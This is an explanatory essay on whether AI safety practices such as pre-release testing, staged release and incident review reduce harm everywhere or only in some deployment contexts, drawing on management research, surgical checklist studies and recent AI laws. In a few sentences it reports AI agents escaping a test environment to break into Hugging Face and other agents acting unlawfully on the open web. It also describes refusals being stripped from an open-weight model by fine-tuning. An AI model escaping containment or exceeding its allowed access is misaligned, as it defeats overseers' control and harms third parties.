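# Whether AI safety practices work everywhere or only in some deployment contexts

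## The three practices and what it means for them to work

AI safety practices are activities that organisations regularly carry out to try to reduce harm from AI systems. Three are common among companies that build large models: testing a model before release, widening access to it in stages, and investigating when something goes wrong. Other industries have similar practices. Drug companies run trials before they sell a medicine, and airlines investigate crashes. It is still unclear whether the three practices reduce harm wherever organisations use them, only in some settings, or only together with other practices.

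The answer affects what governments and companies should require. If testing helps everywhere, it makes sense to require everyone to test, and only the cost is left to debate. If testing helps only in some settings, the same rule will waste effort in the others and may do harm by falsely reassuring people. If testing helps only when the testers can also stop a release, requiring testing alone may achieve nothing.

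A developer trains or modifies a model, and a deployer uses one in a product or in its own work. For example, a bank is a deployer when it builds a customer assistant on a model it rents from someone else. One company can be both, but often the organisation that would notice a problem is not the one that could fix it.

### What each practice consists of

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model or system for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before it is released or put to use. Testers need a version of the model (ideally the one that will ship, with the same safeguards), a list of the harms that worry them, and a set of tasks or hostile requests that would reveal those harms. They may test for an ability, such as helping someone break into a computer network, or a behaviour, such as deleting files without being told to. The testers may be the developer's staff, contractors or a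 public body, and they produce scores and examples of failure. The developer's management usually then decides whether to release the model, release it with added safeguards, retrain it, or hold it back. A deployer can also run an evaluation, using its own documents and its customers' questions, to decide whether to put the system to use.

In a staged release, the developer or deployer first gives access to a few users, or to a few functions, and widens it if what it observes is acceptable. This requires an order for admitting users or switching on functions, a way to monitor what happens, and a standard for going further. Someone then has to compare the observations with the standard and widen access, pause or go back. A staged release can limit the number of people exposed to an unknown fault and give the organisation information that no test could have given. That information is wasted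 if nobody looks at it, or if the date of the next stage was fixed in advance.

Incident review starts after a harm or a near miss. Reviewers use logs, the system's outputs and the accounts of the people involved to find out why it happened, and the organisation changes its systems or procedures to prevent a recurrence. The reviewers may be the team that built the product, a separate safety team or an outside investigator, and they rarely have the power to order the changes they recommend. A review is incomplete if it explains the failure but leads to no changes. Incident review comes too late to help anyone already harmed, but it can protect people whom the same fault would have hurt later.

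### The features of context

A deployment context consists of five features that could plausibly change what a practice achieves: who runs the system, who uses it, the task, the system's tools and permissions, and the form of access.

- Form of access. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, so the host can monitor use and withdraw access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and after that no one can undo the release.
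- Size and resources of the organisation. A large developer can employ full-time testers. A clinic with two IT staff has to rely on what its supplier tells it.
- Users. Trained employees, the general public, children and determined criminals will each use the same model differently.
- Task. A wrong answer about a film's running time costs little. A wrong drug dose may kill.
- Tools and autonomy. Some systems only produce text for a person to read. Others send emails, move money or run code for hours before a person checks the result.

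Researchers on personnel management, from which this subject borrows its main distinctions, drew up similar lists long ago. *Strategic human resource management* (Lengnick-Hall, Lengnick-Hall and colleagues, 2009), a review of about thirty years of that research, describes a 1995 inventory by Jackson and Schuler. The inventory covers technology, structure, size, stage of life and business strategy inside the organisation, and law, politics, labour markets, industry and national culture outside it. Most of this carries over to AI, but the form of access has no good counterpart in personnel management. A developer that regrets publishing a model's parameters can do very little about it, whereas a firm can change its pay scheme the next year.

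With a long enough list of features, we can attribute any failure of a practice to some peculiarity of the context where it failed. So a claim that context matters is useful only if we name the feature beforehand and predict the direction of its effect.

### Four things that "it works" can mean

People who say that a safety practice works may mean any of four things. Adoption means that the organisation has the practice, at least on paper. Faithful execution means that staff carry it out as intended, with the time and access it needs. Detection means that the practice finds real problems. Reduction of harm means that fewer people are harmed, or people are harmed less, than without the practice.

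Suppose a developer plans to publish an open-weight model and has adopted a written rule that staff must first test whether the model will help defraud pensioners. The staff execute the rule faithfully, running every test on the final version, including the hard cases. They detect a useful warning sign, which is that the model writes a convincing fraudulent letter for one request in five. The developer retrains the model until it refuses, then publishes it. A week later, someone removes the refusals by retraining a downloaded copy on a few hundred examples, and fraudsters share the altered copy. The pensioners lose as much money as they would have if nobody had run the test.

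The same repair might well have lasted on a hosted model, because the host keeps the parameters and can also close the fraudsters' accounts. But the fraudsters might still move to another company's model, which would improve the developer's record without reducing the harm to pensioners.

The four outcomes also need not occur in order. A staged release can reduce harm without detecting anything. For example, a fault that would have hurt ten thousand people at full release can hurt at most two hundred if only that many have used the model when the company replaces it for some other reason. The prospect of a test may also lead engineers to build more carefully, so that the test finds nothing.

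The distinction matters in practice because each outcome is harder to observe than the one before. An outsider can establish adoption by reading a policy document, but needs access to records to judge execution and to results to judge detection. Judging whether a practice reduced harm requires comparing the deployment with how it would have gone without the practice. We should therefore expect plenty of evidence about adoption and little about harm. Some of the available numbers will also be misleading. For example, a company that starts to review incidents seriously will probably record more of them, because its staff now have a reason to report them.

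### The three claims

*Modes of theorizing in strategic human resource management* (Delery and Doty, 1996) distinguishes universalistic, contingency and configurational claims about personnel practices, which writers on the subject had conflated. Applied to AI safety, the universalistic view is that a practice improves safety in every setting, though perhaps by different amounts. The contingency view is that a practice's effect depends on features of the setting, and that in some settings the practice may do nothing or cause harm. The configurational view is that outcomes depend on whole combinations of practices and conditions, so no practice has an effect of its own.

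A little notation makes the differences easier to see. Let P be the practice, and let R be the amount by which harm falls when an organisation uses P, compared with the same deployment without it. R might count serious incidents prevented per million uses. In their simplest forms the claims are:

- Universal: R = b, with b above zero, wherever P is used.
- Contingency: R = b + cC, where C is a feature of context (say 1 for a hosted model and 0 for an open-weight one) and c is the difference that the feature makes.
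- Configurational: R = d if P, a second practice Q and the feature C are all present, and R = 0 if any of them is missing.

In this example, P is pre-deployment evaluation and Q is a standing power to delay a release, held by someone other than the product team. The following table shows how much evaluation reduces harm in four settings. The numbers are invented, with b = 4 for the universal claim, b = 1 and c = 6 for the contingency claim, and d = 16 for the configurational claim.

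| Setting | Universal | Contingency | Configurational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, power to delay | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Hosted, no power to delay | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Open-weight, power to delay | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Open-weight, no power to delay | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the four settings are equally common, the average benefit is the same in every column, so a researcher who measured only the average could not tell the three claims apart. A small open-weight developer who relied on that average could be badly misled.

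The table also shows that the universal and contingency views are less opposed than they sound. The benefit in the contingency column varies sevenfold but is positive in every row, so a defender of the universal view who allows for different amounts of benefit can accept all of it. The two views disagree only where b + cC is zero or negative. With b = 2 and c = −5, for instance, the practice prevents two incidents where C is absent and adds three where C is present. The dispute is therefore mostly about the sign of the effect, although its size also matters when the practice costs money that could be spent on something else.

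The contingency and configurational views are harder to tell apart. If b is zero and there is only one relevant condition, they are the same claim, since the practice then does nothing unless C is present. They differ when several conditions have to hold at once. The configurational view also allows more than one good combination. Hosted models might be safe enough with one set of practices and open-weight models with a very different set. Nor does the view require an incomplete set to have zero value. Delery and Gupta (2016), in *Human resource management practices and organizational effectiveness*, suggest that a firm which only motivates its workers, without also giving them skills and the opportunity to use them, may end up performing worse than before. Similarly, an AI safety test could do harm if everyone stopped monitoring the model because the results were good.

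People often count safety practices and take a company with three to be safer than a company with two. This assumes that each practice adds its own benefit regardless of the others, which is the universal view. Delery and Gupta criticize the same habit in their own field, where most researchers say that practices reinforce one another but then measure them by adding up a score.

### What Delery and Doty found in banks

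Delery and Doty's paper is a natural starting point because they tested all three kinds of claim on the same data. They surveyed American banks about how they managed their loan officers and got usable answers from roughly two hundred. They looked at seven practices: promotion from within, formal training, appraisal by results, profit sharing, employment security, a say for employees in decisions, and how tightly the bank defined the job. They measured the banks' financial performance by return on assets and return on equity.

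The universal claim had the most support, though not for every practice. Profit sharing, appraisal by results and employment security were associated with higher returns across the sample, while the other four practices showed no comparable general relationship. The test of the contingency claim used the bank's business strategy as the context, in particular how much it emphasized innovation. Three practices had a relationship with returns that varied with strategy: appraisal by results, employees' say in decisions, and promotion from within. Appraisal by results therefore had both a general association with returns and one that varied with strategy, so neither b nor c in the notation above was zero.

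To test the configurational claim, Delery and Doty described two ideal patterns of employment. In one, the bank trains, promotes and keeps its people, while in the other it hires from outside and pays for results. They then measured how closely each bank matched these patterns. The closeness of the match also accounted for a significant part of the variation in performance, and they concluded that each of the three ways of theorising could explain some of that variation.

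This evidence is weaker than it may look. The survey compared banks with one another and did not follow what happened when a bank changed its practices, so banks may share profits because they are already profitable. It tested "everywhere" only among American banks and for a single job, which is a narrow range for judging whether context matters. Return on equity is also a very different outcome from harm to the public. AI safety can borrow the paper's distinction between the claims and its example of testing them side by side, but not its particular results.

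They did not settle the matter for personnel practices either. In a single sentence, Delery and Gupta cite the 1996 paper both as some support for the idea that individual practices work in a wide range of contexts and as one of the works behind the rival idea that practices have to fit together. Lengnick-Hall and colleagues report that Delery, in a 1998 critique, saw virtually no support for either vertical fit (between practices and strategy) or horizontal fit (among the practices themselves). These were two of the three claims he had helped to test in 1996.

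By 2016 he was more hopeful about combining practices. He and Gupta surveyed personnel staff at American trucking companies and compared the answers with performance data the companies had reported to the government. Companies that combined selective hiring, pay for performance and employee participation in decisions did better, and there was some evidence that the practices strengthened one another. The effects of other combinations varied, so a company that adopted two of the three practices could not expect two thirds of the benefit.

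## The view that core practices help in every setting

The view that core safety practices help in every setting is popular. In a survey of AI experts, nearly all wanted leading developers to test for dangerous abilities before release. Popularity is poor evidence that the practices work, but there are also serious arguments for the view.

### Learning before deciding

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided that the decision-maker interprets it correctly and may ignore it. Consider a manager who can release a model or hold it back. Without a test, she picks whichever option looks better on average. If she runs a test first, she will switch only if the result makes the other option look better, so on average she does at least as well as she would have without it.

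In symbols, let U(a) be the value of an action a, and let P(e) be the probability of a test result e. Then:

Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max E[U(a)]

The left side is the expected value of choosing the best action after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault. Releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −60, and holding back is worth 0. Releasing without a test has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so the manager releases. Now suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If she holds back whatever the test flags and releases the rest, the expected value rises to 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 6.9, so the test is worth 3.9. A test that flagged safe and dangerous models equally often would be worth nothing, but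 it would do no harm, because she would ignore it.

The argument is especially strong when a release is irreversible, because the manager cannot act on anything she learns later. Open-weight models are therefore not an obvious exception to the universal view. The same test could have protected the pensioners in the earlier example if the developer had responded by withholding the weights.

However, the proof assumes that information is free, and this is the assumption most easily broken. Testing takes staff, computing power and time. In the example, a test that costs more than 3.9 is not worth running. The benefit of a test grows with the number of people who will use the model, while the cost may be much the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. A small developer may therefore be right to skip a test that a large one should run. The universal view still holds, since the test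 would have reduced harm, but it becomes less useful for deciding what to do.

False reassurance is a more serious problem because it can increase harm. Suppose the chance of a dangerous fault is 20%. An untested release now has an expected value of −4, so the manager holds the model back. She then runs a test that she believes catches 80% of dangerous models, but it catches only 20%. She releases the model if the test flags nothing, and the expected value of this policy is 0.72 × 10 − 0.16 × 60 = −2.4, which is worse than never testing. The proof therefore applies only when people know how accurate their tests are.

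It also concerns the decision's value to the person who makes it. If the manager gives little weight to harm outside the company, a test result may lead her to release a model she would otherwise have held back out of caution. The public may then lose even though the company gains on average. Finally, a test can cause harm directly, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

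### Similar models, similar failures

Developers build most large models in similar ways. They train a model on a huge body of text and then use reinforcement learning, rewarding it for achieving goals and penalising it for failing. If a fault comes from the shared method, a test that finds it in one company's model is probably worth running on another's.

Twenty-six American attorneys general made a similar argument to Congress in September 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), Anthropic and Meta acknowledged after the Hugging Face attack that their own agents had also reached the open web and acted dangerously and unlawfully there. The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, which they believe leads models to take reckless measures to complete their tasks. They asked for safety testing with consistent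 benchmarks and for government-led incident response, with findings made public so that the whole industry could learn from them.

The letter is a request for legislation, not a study of causes, and three companies are a small sample, but the three incidents probably have something in common. A shared fault would make it likely that the same test will detect the problem at every company, though some companies may be less able to fix it. Relying on the same methods can also leave every company with the same blind spots. If they all run one benchmark, for example, a fault that it misses will go unnoticed everywhere.

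### Rules without exceptions

Almost any developer can find something unusual about its own case. It might argue that its model is only a small update, that its users are professionals, or that a competitor has already released something worse. If a regulator exempts developers case by case for such reasons, the rule may end up binding hardly any of them.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from another industry, Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing modified an existing aircraft so that it could certify the result as a variant and spare airlines costly simulator training. During development, it gave its MCAS flight software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. A rule that treated the MAX as a new aircraft would have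 been harder to satisfy with a series of small reassurances.

Common rules also make it easier to compare companies. If two developers test for the same danger in different ways, an outsider cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a similar reason for requiring standardised disclosure. It finds that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information.

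This is an argument for a universal rule, and a legislator could sensibly accept it even if core practices don't help in every setting. Suppose testing is useless for one developer in ten, and the regulator cannot tell which one. Requiring all ten to test wastes one developer's effort, whereas allowing exemptions may lose the benefit of testing at several of the other nine.

### What the laws require

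The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, test them with hostile inputs, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers who neglect them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply.

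New York and Illinois have followed California in regulating developers of "frontier" models, which both states define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

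| | EU AI Act | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training calculations that trigger the duties | 10^25 (systemic risk) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the fuller duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Yearly independent audit | Not in the Act | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks from 2028 |

Much of this fits the universal view. Both states define "deploy" as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so a developer that publishes an open-weight model has the same duties as one that offers a hosted model. Large developers must also explain how they manage risks when their own staff use a model.

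However, the states leave most of the content to the developers. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers topics such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. Neither state specifies which tests to run or what score is good enough. In Illinois, an auditor will report on whether the company complied and on its internal controls. These audits should produce good evidence that a company adopted its practices and carried them out, but a company could get a good audit report even if its tests detect very little.

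The size thresholds give the contingency view limited support. A threshold for computing power is compatible with a universal effect, since legislators may believe that testing a small model reduces harm by too little to justify the cost. The revenue threshold is harder to explain this way. Two companies with equally powerful models pose similar dangers, yet the one that earns $400 million need not publish a framework or summarise its risk assessments. It must still publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but in both states the penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. The obvious reason for treating the smaller company more leniently is that it has less money and fewer staff, which implies that an organisation's resources affect whether a practice is worth requiring.

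New York moved further in this direction before its law took effect. It replaced computing power with revenue as the test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It also removed "distilled" models from the law's coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, so they may inherit some dangerous abilities while staying under the threshold. Universities doing academic research are also exempt.

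The European Union makes a different concession by letting a provider argue that, in exceptional cases, its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold. Common rules are supposed to prevent this kind of special pleading, although the provider has to make the case. The code of practice also allows simpler compliance for smaller companies.

None of these provisions implies that testing is useless or harmful at small companies. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly contains a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and may then need more legislation. Under that finding, the exemption is provisional and reflects a judgment about the size of the risk.

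The United States still had no federal statute in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers above the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states exceed its requirements.

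### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers a rare chance to see what happens when a safety practice that did well in a study becomes compulsory. The surgical team goes through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist in three stages, before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room, confirming details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

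In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and others published a study comparing patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist. According to the *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*, the study covered eight hospitals in eight countries and counted major complications, including deaths, during the hospital stay for up to 30 days after surgery. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Because the hospitals were so varied, the results looked like good evidence for a universal effect. The WHO estimated that worldwide use would prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

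Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, starting in July 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked each hospital when it had introduced one. For 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the introduction with a three-month period starting three months after it. The two periods included 109,341 and 106,370 procedures. Adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths, while six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

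The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The best estimate was a 9% reduction in the odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, the checklist prevented about 64 deaths in the second period. But the interval excludes any reduction close to the halving found in the 2009 study.

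Urbach, Dimick and colleagues debated the difference in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* in 2019. Haynes and Gawande defended the checklist, objecting that the Ontario study measured results too soon after the checklist was introduced and included many minor outpatient operations, in which patients rarely die. The second objection has some force, since about 61% of the procedures were outpatient. But Urbach and colleagues had found that mortality among inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which is also far from a halving.

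Haynes and Gawande put more weight on how hospitals introduced the checklist. Scotland combined it with a carefully supported national safety programme, and deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%, with no similar change among patients who did not have operations. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, with no similar fall at other hospitals in the state. England made the checklist compulsory early and without such support. Staff there recorded using it at very high rates, but meaningful use was inconsistent.

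Urbach and Dimick replied that such results come from selection. South Carolina as a whole showed no effect on mortality, and the hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme probably differ from the rest in other ways. They said the same of a Dutch hospital where overall mortality did not fall significantly, but patients with fully completed checklists had less than half the odds of dying. Staff may well skip the checklist in an emergency. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that staff at a hospital in Nepal had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. Comparing complete with incomplete checklists may therefore partly mean comparing less sick patients with sicker ones. The only randomised trial published at the time covered just two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths.

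Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in early 2013. Lucian Leape of Harvard wrote an editorial on the study, and *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* in The Hospitalist carried his remarks. If he was right to doubt those figures, the study measured the effect of recording that a checklist was used, which may differ from the effect of using one. Poor support explains less than Haynes and Gawande suggest, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had some special intervention or educational programme, though we do not know how good those programmes were.

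Selection and poor execution could both be part of the explanation, and the data cannot separate them. The evidence is consistent with a small benefit everywhere, but it strongly suggests that the large benefit seen in eight varied hospitals will not appear wherever a government requires the practice. Haynes and Gawande accepted that it may be impossible to separate the checklist's effect from that of the training around it. The worrying parallel for AI is that Illinois and New York can enforce requirements for documents and reports much more easily than requirements for attentive testing.

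### Completing every process and still failing

Barkett and colleagues object more generally that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those processes. They borrow the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The term describes how people gradually come to see a breach of safety norms as normal because nothing terrible has followed.

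Engineers had openly documented erosion in the shuttle's booster seals for years, but each time a shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching because of the cold, but by then they were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. Administrators overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. Barkett and colleagues attribute such failures to four causes, all of which they see in AI companies today: schedule pressure, false assurance from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from the people who could act, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee.

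Past success is evidence of safety, but weak evidence when disasters are rare, so they go slightly too far in calling the inference logically invalid. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. A vehicle with a one in twenty-five chance of disaster on each flight would complete its first twenty-four flights safely about 38% of the time, since 0.96^24 ≈ 0.38. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence of safety. AI developers have even weaker evidence, because each new model differs from the one whose record they are relying on.

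If this account is right, it undermines the argument from the value of information. The proof assumes a manager who interprets results correctly and changes her mind when they are bad. In an organisation that has drifted, each reassuring result makes the next release easier to approve and people explain away the alarming ones, so testing may make a bad decision look justified.

The evidence for the objection has limits, which Barkett and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They chose three cases that ended in disaster (the third is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident), which can show how drift happens but not how often it ends badly or how many other disasters the same reviews prevented. They have no direct proof that AI companies are drifting, and they accept that when safety researchers leave or companies revise their safety policies, this could also be a sign of organisations learning. To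 tell the difference, they suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors.

The objection is also partly compatible with the universal view. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of thirty-three studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They recommend remedies for AI developers in general, including safety staff who can stop a release without being overruled by managers who want to ship, and staged releases that proceed only when there is positive evidence of safety. So they accept that some practices help widely, but doubt that the current versions do.

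Illinois's audits address part of this criticism. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and writes the framework that the auditor checks.

### Common functions, local forms

A defender of the universal view can respond with a weaker claim, that in every setting someone should look for serious faults before a decision becomes hard to reverse, limit the damage while much is still unknown, and learn from failures. How organisations do these things may vary. A clinic's own testing, for example, might consist only of trying the system on a few dozen old cases.

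Surgeons already treat the checklist this way. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* notes that many American hospitals adapted the WHO's list to their own needs. In Ontario, 79 hospitals used a Canadian version, nine wrote their own and four used the WHO's. Urbach and colleagues found that the effect did not vary substantially with the version. This weakly supports letting each hospital choose its own version, since none had a clear effect on deaths.

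The weaker claim risks becoming impossible to refute. If a company tests its model and harm follows anyway, a defender can always say the company chose the wrong form or never really performed the function. To avoid this, we have to decide in advance what counts as performing the function, without referring to whether harm decreased. For testing before release, a reasonable standard is that someone looked for named dangers using a method known to find them at least some of the time, and that the result reached a person who could still stop the release and might have done so.

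Under that standard, the claim still requires some test in every setting, though special circumstances can justify a different kind. A small company may rely on its supplier's results, provided that the supplier tested for the relevant dangers and the company can still refuse the product. A company that tests only after irrevocably committing to a release date fails the standard, even if its paperwork is good. The claim would be false if, in some type of deployment, organisations that met the standard, whichever form of testing they chose, caused at least as much harm as those that did not test.

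## The view that context decides whether a practice works

Supporters of the contingency view expect that in some deployments, a well-run test or review makes people no safer. They can draw on about seventy years of research into organisations, which began with doubts that there is one best way to run a company.

The British sociologist Joan Woodward thought that no single way of organising suited every firm. *Technology and organization* (2010), a collection of essays in her honour, describes her research published in 1958, which found that firms did better when they organised themselves to suit their production technology. A structure that suits a workshop making single items to order might therefore work poorly in a chemical plant that runs around the clock. Garrity (2026) notes in *Joan Woodward* that critics found her work oversimplified and limited in scope.

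Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, studied American firms in chemicals, food and packaging, and argued that the right structure depends on conditions outside the firm, such as how quickly technology and markets change. In the same year James Thompson published a book about how organisations cope with uncertainty. These works founded what is now called contingency theory. They were about the structure of whole organisations, and researchers took some decades to ask whether the success of particular practices also depends on context.

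### Doubts about world-class factories

Total quality management, in which all employees work to prevent defects, and lean production, which cuts stock and waste, spread through manufacturing in the late twentieth century. Their promoters often presented them as best for every organisation. Sousa and Voss (2008), in *Contingency research in operations management practices*, reviewed 35 studies of whether such practices depend on context.

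They had several reasons for doubt. Promoters often relied on stories about "excellent" or "world class" manufacturers, which tended to be large and in global, high-tech or fiercely competitive industries. The surveys that linked the practices to good performance mostly sampled the same kind of firm. Some studies also found that particular practices had no significant effect, perhaps because the effect depended on something the researchers had not measured. And many firms reported trouble introducing the practices. Such trouble could mean that the practice did not suit the firm, although a believer could equally say that it is part of becoming excellent.

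AI has a similar sampling problem because the best-documented safety practices come from a few very large developers. Those practices may not suit a clinic that copies them, just as Toyota's may not suit a small workshop.

Sousa and Voss sorted the features of context into four groups: country and culture, firm size, strategy (such as whether a firm makes goods to order), and a mixed group that included industry and plant age. Most of the studies reported that context mattered, but the effect of firm size depended on the practice. Researchers found differences between large and small firms in lean production but none in quality management.

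### Three meanings of fit

The claim that a practice "fits" its context can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

- Selection: organisations in different contexts use different practices. The researcher assumes that they have settled on what suits them and does not check whether it improves performance.
- Interaction: the same practice has a different effect on performance in different contexts. This is the R = b + cC of the earlier notation, and Delery and Doty tested it when they asked whether a bank's strategy changed the value of its personnel practices.
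- System: a whole set of practices matches a whole set of circumstances, and several different matches may be equally good. The configurational view is a claim of this kind.

Suppose a survey finds that hospitals review AI incidents far more often than advertising agencies do. This is selection fit, and it does not show that incident review works better in hospitals, because the hospitals may hold reviews only to satisfy an insurer. To establish interaction fit, a researcher would have to compare harm in hospitals that hold reviews with harm in hospitals that do not, make the same comparison for agencies, and see whether the reduction in harm differs.

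Of the 35 studies, 24 looked only for selection fit. Another seven looked at interaction and four at systems, but some of these were purely theoretical or did not measure performance directly. Going by Sousa and Voss's table, only six studies collected data on performance and compared it across contexts. Five of the six found that context made a difference. One of them, by Kathuria and Partovi in 1999, found that managers performed better when two kinds of personnel practice, building relationships and delegating, matched the plant's emphasis on flexible production. A third kind, organising the work itself, showed no such effect.

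So there is some support for contingency in factories, but much less than a count of 35 studies suggests. Sousa and Voss also explain why the practices firms use are a poor guide to what works. Firms adopt practices because customers or governments demand them, because they want to look respectable, or because other firms are doing the same. A firm may keep using a practice that does not suit it, which Sousa and Voss call a "panacea", or neglect one that would help. They advise researchers to measure fit only after a practice is well established. Haynes and Gawande made much the same objection to the Ontario checklist study.

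In an older test, from 1985, Drazin and Van de Ven examined 629 units of the state employment services in California and Wisconsin. They found support for selection and system fit but not for interaction fit. Units with different tasks tended to have different structures, but matching a single structural feature to the task did not reliably predict better performance. Doubts about contingency theory were common by then. *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory*, written when the theory had dominated the field for nearly two decades, mentions growing concern over its "apparent inability" to succeed empirically.

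### Accidents that no practice prevents

In some settings, every safety practice might eventually fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a catastrophic accident, however well people run it. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and it is tightly coupled if one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A system can have one feature without the other, as with a dam, which is tightly coupled but fairly simple, or a university, which is complex but loosely coupled. A group of AI agents that hand tasks to one another and act within seconds could well have both.

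Even if Perrow is right that accidents in such systems are inevitable, a practice might still halve their number, which would make R positive. He also argued that safeguards add complexity and can therefore cause accidents. That would make R negative in some settings, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators replied by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits the researchers found in these "high-reliability organisations". Staff worry constantly about failure and study near misses, and they distrust simple explanations. A small group always knows how the whole operation is running. Teams practise improvising,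 and anyone can raise an alarm and stop the work.

Dietterich is optimistic about safety practices, but he concludes that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. His example is face recognition, which the South Wales police used at fifteen public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false. Such a system could still be safe if someone carefully checks every alarm. That safeguard is impossible for an American officer who has face recognition in a body camera and is facing a person believed to be armed, because the officer has no time to check. The example is an illustration, not a finding, because Dietterich did not know what procedures the Welsh police followed.

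Neither side of this debate has strong evidence. Researchers studying high-reliability organisations chose ones with good records, so they could not tell how many organisations with the same habits had bad records. Promoters of world-class manufacturing made the same mistake. Perrow's claim has a different weakness, because a plant without an accident may not have had one yet.

### Why a safe model may not make a safe deployment

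Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the best-known argument that context decides whether an AI safety practice works. In their example, someone asks a model to write an email reminding a colleague about a deadline and telling her to open the attachment. The email is ordinary office correspondence if the attachment is a timetable, but phishing if it is malicious software. Because the model never sees the attachment, a developer can't reliably stop it from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

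They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can do a great deal by requesting accurate summaries of real news stories and adding the misleading context himself. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false content did.

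If they are right, testing whether a model refuses harmful requests cannot establish that a deployment is safe from misuse. They want most defences to be where the harm would occur, such as email scanners that block dangerous links. They also think a model's host can detect misuse afterwards much more easily than the model can at the time, because the host can look at hundreds of requests from the same account. They still want testers to find out what new things attackers can do, so that defenders have early warning.

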